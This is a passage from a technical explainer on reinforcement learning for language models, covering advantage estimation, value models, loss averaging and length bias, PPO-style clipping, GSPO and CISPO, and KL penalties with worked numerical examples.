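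It then adds up the errors from that token to the end, giving less weight to those further away:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose a three-token response earns a final reward of 1, with $\gamma=1$. The value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.2 before the third. The one-step errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Programs compute the advantages from the last token to the first, adding $\lambda$ times the next token's advantage to each error. With $\lambda=0.95$, the third advantage is 0.8, the second is −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the first is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.44.

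| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One-step error | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The second token looks like a mistake, since the predicted reward falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after the policy writes it. The update makes this token less likely with $\lambda=0$, but more likely with $\lambda=1$ because the response succeeded in the end.

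Lambert gives $\lambda=0.95$ as a common default for language models. In this short example, the results are close to those of $\lambda=1$, but the weights shrink quickly over a longer text. An error 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. In a response of 500 tokens, the final reward therefore has almost no direct effect on the opening, and the early tokens get nearly all their credit from the value model.

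### Where bias enters

At $\lambda=1$, the later predictions cancel and the advantage is $R-\hat V(s_t)$. The remaining prediction depends only on the text before the token, so it is an ordinary baseline. A bad value model then makes the updates noisier but leaves them correct on average.

At any lower $\lambda$, the advantage also depends on $\hat V(s_{t+1})$, a prediction about text that includes the token itself. Suppose the true expected reward after the second token was 0.7, not the predicted 0.2. The token improved the response by 0.1, yet at $\lambda=0$ it gets an advantage of −0.4 each time the policy writes it, and more samples don't correct the error. The third token's advantage is also wrong, but this doesn't bias the gradient, because the prediction of 0.2 is the same whichever third token the policy draws. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because, even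 with unlimited data, a biased gradient can lead to a policy that isn't a local optimum.

If every prediction is 0.1 too high, the difference between two neighbouring predictions is still right because the errors cancel. The token that ends the response has no later prediction, so the error there doesn't cancel. At $\lambda=0$, continuing would then look 0.1 better than stopping.

### How well value models assign credit

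Three teams have tested value models directly, all on mathematics problems with a checked final answer (RLVR). Their results may not apply to a learned reward, which can depend on qualities, such as tone, that build up across a whole response.

Kazemnejad and colleagues took a 7-billion-weight model trained with PPO and had it continue each partial solution 256 times, to estimate the true probability of success at each step. The value model's predictions were within 0.05 of that probability at most 65% of the time. When it picked the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, possibly because later steps look less like its training data.

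This value model was good by the usual measure, explained variance. Across the team's experiments, value models explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. A model could do that largely by identifying which problems are hard, but a problem's difficulty doesn't indicate which of two next steps is better.

A bigger value model doesn't seem to fix this. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained standard value models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to predict the success of one fixed policy. The errors were similar at every size and varied widely between repeated runs. The team attributes this partly to the models producing each estimate in one pass through the network, when judging a half-finished proof may take several steps of reasoning. They instead propose a value model that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10.

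| Candidate next segments | Chance | Standard value model | Reasoning value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The percentages show how often each value model picked the best candidate. Standard value models carry some information, but even the reasoning version failed to pick the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time. GPT-5 was less accurate than a trained value model with 8 billion weights, even when its prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained model. A value depends on what this particular policy will write next, and even a stronger model can't predict that from the text alone.

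Better credit assignment modestly improved the trained policy. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the reasoning value model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for PPO with a standard value model, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Each training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as one in standard PPO.

### Sampling from the middle of a response

A language model can restart from any point in a text, so a trainer can measure the value of that point instead of predicting it. Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO splits each solution into steps, has the policy write nine continuations from the start of each step, and takes their average reward as the value. The change in value from the start of one step to the start of the next is the advantage of every token in the first step. The value estimates are noisy but unbiased, and 70% to 90% of them were within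 0.05 of the true value.

Generating the extra text made each training iteration take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-weight model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-weight model. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy, so it reached that accuracy about 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one.

These were short solutions from 2024-era models. A solution of ten steps needs 90 extra continuations, and reasoning models now write answers many thousands of tokens long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that the number of continuations grows with the length of the response. It adds that restarting the model from a partial text may not exactly restore the state in which the model wrote it, so the estimates are unbiased only for this restarting procedure.

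Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, instead give the value model other complete responses to the same prompt, with their rewards, before it estimates the value of a partial response. These examples show what a correct answer looks like and what mistakes the policy tends to make. In the middle third of responses, where prediction is hardest, the model's error fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

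As in RLOO, the other responses can inform the baseline without biasing the gradient estimate. Another value model could see the judged response and its reward. It learned to repeat the reward, which would make every advantage zero.

The table gives the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-weight policy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after PPO with each type of value model.

| Value model | $\lambda=0.99$ | $\lambda=0$ |
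|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Reads other responses | 16.6% | 29.3% |

The policy started at 9.5%, and GRPO raised it to 19.0%. The better value model made a large difference at $\lambda=0$, where all the credit for tokens before the last comes from its predictions, but no real difference at $\lambda=0.99$, as one would expect if it serves mostly as a baseline there. Part of the lead over GRPO may come from extra data, since the value model learned from 32 stored responses to each prompt, while GRPO trained on only 1,024 responses in total. The experiment covered one small model, and the team did not update the value model as the policy changed, so it is unclear whether the gain would last through a long training run.

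### Rewards for steps and subtasks

Another option is to reward each step of a solution, using a process reward model to rate the steps. Lambert explains that in the version of GRPO for such rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. If each step's own reward also counts towards its tokens' advantages, three steps with normalised rewards of −1, 0.5 and 1 give their tokens advantages of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.

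Shan and colleagues object that models that reward individual steps need expensive labels and that a policy can learn to exploit them. Step rewards become part of what the policy is trained to maximise, whereas errors in a value model used only as a baseline don't change that objective. If every plausible-looking step earns a positive reward, for instance, the policy may gain by writing more steps.

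Terzolo and colleagues divide the reward among subtasks without changing its total. For each type of task, they list subtasks such as finding objects and reasoning about results. The policy grades its own attempt at each subtask from 1 to 5 and identifies the turn that decided the subtask's outcome. Each subtask's share of the reward is proportional to its grade minus 1. The method subtracts the group's average share for that subtask from this value, multiplies the result by a preset weight and concentrates the credit on tokens near the identified turn.

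Suppose two attempts both earn a reward of 0.4. The first gets grades of 5 for collecting items and 1 for interpreting results, and the second gets the reverse. All of the reward then goes to collecting in the first attempt and to interpreting in the second. If the group contains only these two attempts, collecting and interpreting each have an average share of 0.2, so collecting has an advantage of 0.2 in the first attempt and −0.2 in the second, before weighting. Under GRPO, every advantage would be 0.

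The team compared the method with GRPO on four agent tasks, using a model with 4 billion weights:

| Task | Gain over GRPO | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 11.5 points | −11% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 9.8 points | +139% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | within noise | +126% |
| DeepResearch (long research reports) | within noise | +64% |

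The gains came on tasks where an attempt often did well on one subtask and badly on another. Some of the improvement may come from letting the policy reflect on failed attempts, retry them and learn from the successful retries, which the new method does and plain GRPO does not. The confidence intervals, such as 9.8 to 13.3 points for ScienceWorld, reflect the choice of test examples but not the variation between training runs. The lists of subtasks also needed several rounds of manual revision.

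*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to both turns and tokens when training agents. It gives each turn its own advantage and adds a correction for each token. These corrections average zero within the turn's response, so they move credit between tokens without changing the total.

### How averaging the loss affects length

Even when all the tokens in a response have the same advantage, they may not contribute equally to the update. A training program combines the losses of thousands of tokens into one number, and it can weight them in different ways. Lambert illustrates this with a batch of two responses, one of 4 tokens and one of 7, both with an advantage of 2. The table shows the weight on each token and the total for each response.

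| Averaging rule | Each token of 4 | Each token of 7 | Total, 4 tokens | Total, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then across responses | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Over all tokens in the batch | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Sum divided by a fixed length, here 7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1 |

**Averaging within each response** is the rule in standard GRPO. It gives each response equal weight, whereas the policy gradient sums over tokens without dividing by length. Tokens in short correct answers get a larger push than those in long ones, so the policy learns to keep correct answers short. Averaging also reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, so the policy drifts towards longer mistakes. If two wrong answers have the same advantage and one is ten times as long, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty.

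The net effect on response length depends on how often the policy is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. It describes the effect as small in GRPO, where positive and negative contributions roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that can drop whole responses from an update. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives evidence that training on wrong answers lengthens responses. In a supervised version of the training, the model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer ones than the model trained only on correct responses.

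The responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this bias may explain part of the growth. The paper also found division by response length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula does not call for it.

The bias can also make responses too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, and their tokens also got larger weights, so the policy learned to report fewer objects. The developers switched to a fixed divisor.

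**Averaging over all tokens**, the rule in DAPO, gives every token in the batch the same weight, so long responses have more total influence. *EviRover* (2026) criticises this for agents, whose longest attempts are often full of failed searches and repetition. Suppose a group has two correct responses of 100 tokens with an advantage of 1 and two wrong ones of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −1. The advantages add up to zero across responses, but the negative advantage applies to ten times as many tokens as the positive one. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) makes the same point and finds neither this rule nor averaging within responses fully satisfactory.

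This imbalance does not by itself bias the gradient. The derivation gives every token the same weight, so a long response should contribute more terms. For freshly sampled responses, the extra negative pushes on irrelevant tokens cancel on average. But in a single batch they can dominate the update, and a few very long responses can supply most of it.

**Dividing by a fixed length**, as Dr. GRPO does, also weights all tokens equally, so within one batch it differs from averaging over all tokens only in step size. Across batches, averaging gives each token less weight when responses are long, while a fixed divisor keeps the weight constant. The resulting update matches the policy gradient up to a constant factor and adds no preference for short or long answers beyond the one in the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's changes increase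 gradient variance.

One line of code often sets the averaging rule. *What Broke & Why* describes two runs with the same data, rewards and settings except for this rule. One policy drifted towards concise answers, while the other learned to ramble. Lambert adds that the balance between short and long responses can flip when a program splits a batch into smaller parts and adds up their gradients. If the program averages each part over its own tokens, a token's weight depends on which responses are in the same part.

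## Limiting how far the model moves

Baselines and better credit assignment make the policy gradient estimate more accurate, but even an exact gradient gives only the slope at the current weights. The slope changes as the weights move, so a long step along the gradient can make the model worse.

Suppose a policy answers complaints in one of three tones, and a single weight $w$ sets the logits, which are $-w$ for a curt reply, 2 for a friendly one and $w$ for a gushing one. A friendly reply earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. At $w=-3$, the policy is friendly 27% of the time and curt almost all the rest, and the slope of the expected reward with respect to $w$ is 0.195. An update that adds 3 to $w$ brings it to 0, where the policy is friendly 79% of the time. An update that adds 12 brings it to 9, where nearly every reply is gushing and the probability of a friendly one is 0.0009. If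 the initial slope had held over that whole step, the expected reward would have risen by 2.3, although the maximum possible reward is 1.

The damage lasts because the policy generates its own training data. In supervised learning, a bad step doesn't change the dataset, so the next batch still contains correct answers. In this example, a batch of 64 replies from the damaged policy has only a 6% chance of containing a friendly one. Without one, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. Even with the exact gradient, a step at the learning rate that caused the jump would now move $w$ back by just 0.06.

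Developers limit how far the model moves from two different policies. PPO and related methods limit its distance from the old policy, which is the policy that generated the current batch. Because the old policy changes with every batch, the model can stay close to it each time and still end up far from the reference model after 2,000 batches. The KL penalty limits the distance from the reference model over the whole run.

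### The importance ratio

Writing responses takes a lot of computation, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy has changed, but the remaining responses still come from the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Weighting each reward by the importance ratio, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, corrects the average:

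$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)=J(\theta)$$

In the example with "good" (reward 3) and "bad" (reward 1), suppose the old policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the current policy gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The ratios of current to old probability are 1.25 and 0.625. The weighted average over the old policy's output is 0.6 × 1.25 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.625 × 1 = 2.5, which equals the current policy's expected reward.

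PPO uses a separate ratio for each token:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad\nabla_\theta\,(w_tA_t)=w_tA_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

At the first step on a batch, every ratio is 1 and this is the ordinary policy gradient. At later steps it is an approximation, because each token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for how likely the current policy was to write the text before it. *EPIC* (2026) identifies the exact weight as the prefix ratio, the product of the ratios of all tokens up to that point. The approximation is good only while this product stays close to 1, which is another reason to keep the policy near the old one.

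### From trust regions to clipping

In numerical optimisation, a trust region is the area around the current point where an approximation is reliable enough to follow. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), introduced in 2015, applied this idea to policies. It maximised the average of $w_tA_t$ while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed limit. Each update required a linear approximation of the objective, a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence and a special solver.

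Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced all this with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The last column of the table shows the number that multiplies the token's log-probability gradient.

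| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The gradient is zero when the policy has already moved the token's probability in the desired direction by more than 20%. In those two rows, the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant. In the other two rows, the probability has moved the wrong way, so PPO keeps the gradient that would correct it.

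Even when clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, updates from other tokens can still move its ratio, say from 1.3 to 1.5, because they change the same weights. A single large step can also move a ratio past the limit before clipping takes effect. If developers take only one step per batch, all the ratios are 1 and clipping never applies.

The multiplier in the last row of the table has no lower bound. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.0001 and the current one gives it 0.01, the ratio is 100, and with an advantage of −1 the multiplier is −100. This can happen when rewarding one response also makes a similar bad one more likely. A few such tokens can dominate an update. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), which trains a student model under a teacher's guidance, uses dual clipping to limit this. The objective for a negative advantage stops falling once the ratio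 reaches 3, so beyond that point the gradient is zero. As a result, a bad token whose probability has more than tripled gets no correction from that batch. Lambert lists the same cap as the default in verl, a library for reinforcement learning.

Schulman et al. used seven simulated robotics tasks to compare several limits on how far the policy moves, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

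| Limit on the update | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Clipping, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clipping, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 0.70 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |

The penalties in this comparison apply to the distance from the old policy. The adaptive version doubles $\beta$ if the KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times its target and halves it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. The average score without a limit is negative because of one task, in which training made the policy much worse than random. These policies were tiny networks trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about pretrained language models.

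*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes two effects of clipping. Clipping discourages moves far from the old policy, and it lowers the gradient variance by leaving out samples with large importance ratios.

Clipping also lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. With a ratio limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its gradient disappears, but one with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes limiting the absolute change in probability to 0.1 instead. This method scored 86.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 85.8% for ratio clipping, but the margin of error was 1.1 points. DAPO keeps the ratio but raises its upper limit to 1.28.

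Below the upper limit, the ratio also gives a larger push to good tokens that have already become more likely. A token with a ratio of 1.19 gets a larger push than an equally good one with a ratio of 0.7, even though the second has become less likely. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) calls this a self-reinforcing loop.

### Long responses and mixtures of experts

Small changes to individual tokens add up to a large change in a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability ratio of 1.01, PPO clips none of them, yet the whole response has become $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$ times as likely. Weighting the response by that product would be exact, but a single response would then outweigh thousands of others. The geometric mean of the token ratios is only 1.01.

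Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. A slight change in the weights can send a token to different experts, so its probability may jump even though the model as a whole has barely changed. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, measured this at Alibaba's Qwen team in a 48-layer model with 30 billion weights. After each gradient update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response were different. (Differences between the software that writes responses and the software that trains on them can also distort the ratios.)

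The Qwen team reported that GRPO training of very large models could collapse, often irreversibly. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint did not fix the problem, even with new clip ranges, longer responses or different prompts. This suggests that some of the damage occurred before the collapse was visible. For the 30-billion-weight model, the team's published curves show that GRPO converged properly only with Routing Replay. This technique records which experts the old policy used and activates the same ones when computing the current policy's probabilities, which requires extra memory and communication.

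*What Broke & Why* describes a similar failure, in which a plain GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model collapsed at step 10 with a reward of −0.95. Both accounts support the routing explanation.

Zheng and colleagues claim more broadly that token ratios misuse importance sampling because each one is based on a single sampled token. That makes a ratio noisy, but it is still correct on average for a given preceding text. The systematic error comes from ignoring how the probability of the preceding text has changed.

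### GSPO and CISPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), the Qwen team's solution, gives the whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log w_t\right)$$

Group Sequence Policy Optimization applies PPO's clipped objective to the geometric mean of a response's token probability ratios, so it keeps or drops the whole response. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, the changes cancel, which makes the mean less sensitive to changes in expert routing in mixture-of-experts models. Like the per-token ratio, the geometric mean is not an exact importance weight for the response.

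GSPO needs a much narrower clip range than methods that clip token ratios. Zheng and colleagues used limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 for GSPO, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. A 1,000-token response reaches the 1.0004 limit when it has become about 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response when it has become about 55 times as likely. With a limit of 1.2, the 1,000-token response would have to become about $10^{79}$ times as likely before GSPO clipped it, so the limit would have no practical effect. *What Broke & Why* warns that forgetting to rescale the range can ruin a run without any obvious error.

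In the Qwen team's experiments, GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and learned faster than GRPO did with it, while clipping about 100 times as many tokens. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the benefit came from weighting by the ratio or from clipping. On another Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, GSPO had nearly the same learning curve with and without the ratio as a weight. This is probably because ratios so close to 1 hardly change the gradient, whereas clipping determines which responses contribute to it. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), however, argues that a shared ratio makes credit for individual tokens less precise and that narrow clipping limits can slow learning.

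Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO) addresses the opposite concern, that clipping discards tokens worth learning from. MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). When its researchers trained a model with GRPO, long reasoning failed to develop. They traced this to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The base model rarely produced these words, so the first update on a batch could easily push their ratios past the limit. The clipped words then contributed nothing to the rest of the 16 updates on that batch.

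CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min(w_t,\,c)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

With a cap of $c=1.2$, the multipliers for the four cases in the PPO table would be 0.7, 1.2, −0.7 and −1.2. Every token still contributes to the gradient, and a ratio of 100 with a negative advantage also gives −1.2 instead of −100. The MiniMax researchers acknowledge that the cap introduces a small bias. CISPO also keeps raising the probability of a good token after it has already risen a lot, so it limits each token's influence but not how far the policy moves.

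In a competition mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many steps. MiniMax still used CISPO a year later, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The evidence for GSPO and CISPO comes mainly from the companies that developed them and from tasks with checkable answers.

### The KL penalty and its ideal policy

None of these methods limits how far the policy drifts over many batches. The KL penalty does, by charging the policy $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model:

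$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. The divergence is zero only if the policy gives each response the same probability as the reference model does.

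The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives in a few lines. First write the reward as $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine it with the penalty:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

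The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a proper policy, and the objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad J=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy's weights, the best policy is $\pi^*$, which brings the remaining divergence to zero.

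For two responses, $Z$ cancels and only the gap between their rewards matters:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.5$, a reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the better one over the worse one by $e^2\approx7.4$. If the reference model was equally likely to write either, the ideal policy writes the better one 88% of the time. If the reference model wrote the better one only 1% of the time, the ideal policy writes it 7% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy.

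Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better response at odds of 2.7 to 1. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the ideal policy would write them in the same proportion. With a small enough $\beta$, it would almost always write the better response, even if the human preference is modest.

### In the reward or in the loss

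Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward when they trained InstructGPT. GRPO instead adds it to the loss as a separate term for each token. Write $\rho_t$ for the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. On average, Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, show that the gradient of the penalty, before multiplying by $\beta$, is

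$$\text{in the reward:}\;\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\rho_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\qquad\text{in the loss:}\;\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and the loss uses a correct gradient for each token. Suppose an opening word has $\rho=0.1$ but leads into a passage whose tokens add up to 3. A penalty in the reward charges the word 3.1, whereas a penalty in the loss charges it only 0.1. Only the first matches the objective, because the opening word affects what the policy writes afterwards.

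The exact version is noisier because each token's penalty depends on all the tokens that follow. Zhang and Ba argue that for reasoning, where responses are long and rewards reliable, developers should put the penalty in the loss. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that the full gradient reduced the divergence faster when a model with 8 billion weights was trained to imitate one with 70 billion. The two results don't conflict, because Zhang and Ba's concerns performance on the task, while Tang and Munos's concerns the divergence itself.

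GRPO's division by the standard deviation also rescales the penalty if it is part of the reward, but not if it is in the loss. In the loss, the penalty's effective strength is therefore $\beta$ times the standard deviation. This makes it weakest in groups with nearly equal rewards, where GRPO also most enlarges the reward model's errors.

### Faulty estimates of the penalty

Programs can't compute the divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. Many estimate its value correctly and then differentiate the estimate, which can give the wrong gradient. The weights affect both the quantity being averaged and how often the policy writes each response, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

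In the example with a neutral reference model, a single logit sets the policy's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.368, and its slope with respect to the logit is 0.198.

| Estimate, with $u=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | If A | If B | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log u$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
| $\log u+1/u-1$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 |
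| $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 |

The plain estimate has the right value, but differentiating it adds noise without penalising the model, because its gradient is just the log-probability gradient, which averages zero. The same estimate works when a program subtracts it from the reward as a fixed number, because the policy gradient then accounts for how often the policy produces each response.

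GRPO uses the second estimate, which also has the right value and usually varies less. But its average slope is that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which leads to a different ideal policy. With a reward gap of 1, a neutral reference model and $\beta=0.5$, the better response ends up with a probability of 81% instead of 88%, and at $\beta=0.1$, 95% instead of 99.995%. The third estimate has the right slope, although its value is wrong.

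Tang and Munos say the problem may affect widely used open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct. They regard the reversed divergence as a bug, although other researchers treat it as a design choice. In their test on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-weight model, the GRPO-style estimate and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model. Differentiating the plain estimate gave the worst trade-off. The choice mattered much more in the imitation experiment, where the two models started far apart and the GRPO-style estimate made little progress.

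Correcting the gradient requires little extra code. Zhang and Ba multiply an estimate of the divergence by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so the estimate keeps its value, but differentiating the ratio restores the missing part of the gradient. They also reduce noise by computing the divergence exactly for the most likely next tokens and sampling only from the rest. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives another unbiased gradient estimator that replaces the sampled token's contribution with an average over all possible next tokens.

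### Moving the reference model

With a fixed reference model, a strong penalty for moving away from it prevents large improvements, while a weak one allows the policy to lose good responses during training.

This loss can happen even with exact gradients and a perfect reward. Suppose a policy gives three responses probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%, and their rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0. After one average REINFORCE step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are 9.6%, 74.4% and 16.0%. The expected reward rises from 0.77 to 0.80, but the best response becomes less likely. Each logit changes in proportion to its response's probability, so the common, nearly optimal response gains the most.

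*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this effect can be extreme. In its example, the base model writes the best response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE makes that response exponentially rare while the expected reward keeps rising. Training then stalls for an exponentially long time before the response recovers. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy takes effect only after most of the damage has occurred. The proof doesn't establish how often such cases arise in language models.

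Their remedy is to replace the reference model with the latest policy at regular intervals, so that each phase can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. For a simplified model with frozen internal features, Huang and colleagues prove that this reaches a near-optimal policy, and that the amount of training needed depends on how often the base model already writes optimal responses. In this analysis, the penalty limits the ratios, and clipping mainly reduces the harm from the large ones that remain. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that resetting its reference model every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance on reasoning tasks than never resetting it.

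In RLHF, however, resets weaken the protection against reward-model errors. Each completed phase multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. Ten phases at $\beta=5$ therefore lead to the same ideal policy as one phase at $\beta=0.5$, and more phases move the policy further. Huang and colleagues treat the reward as the true goal in their theory, so they don't count this drift as harmful. Many RLVR developers drop the KL penalty, as MiniMax did with CISPO, but rewards based on checked answers have fewer errors for the policy to exploit than learned rewards do.

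Zhang and Ba move the reference model gradually instead. After every step, they update its weights as an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With $\eta=0.99$, for example, the reference model closes 1% of its gap to the policy at each step. If the policy moved at a constant speed, the reference model would trail it by about 100 steps. The penalty then discourages fast changes but allows slow drift to continue indefinitely.

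The brake can itself cause instability. Zhang and Ba show that, for slowly changing gradients, the gap between the two models stays under control only if

$$\alpha\,\beta\,\lambda_{\max}<1+\eta$$

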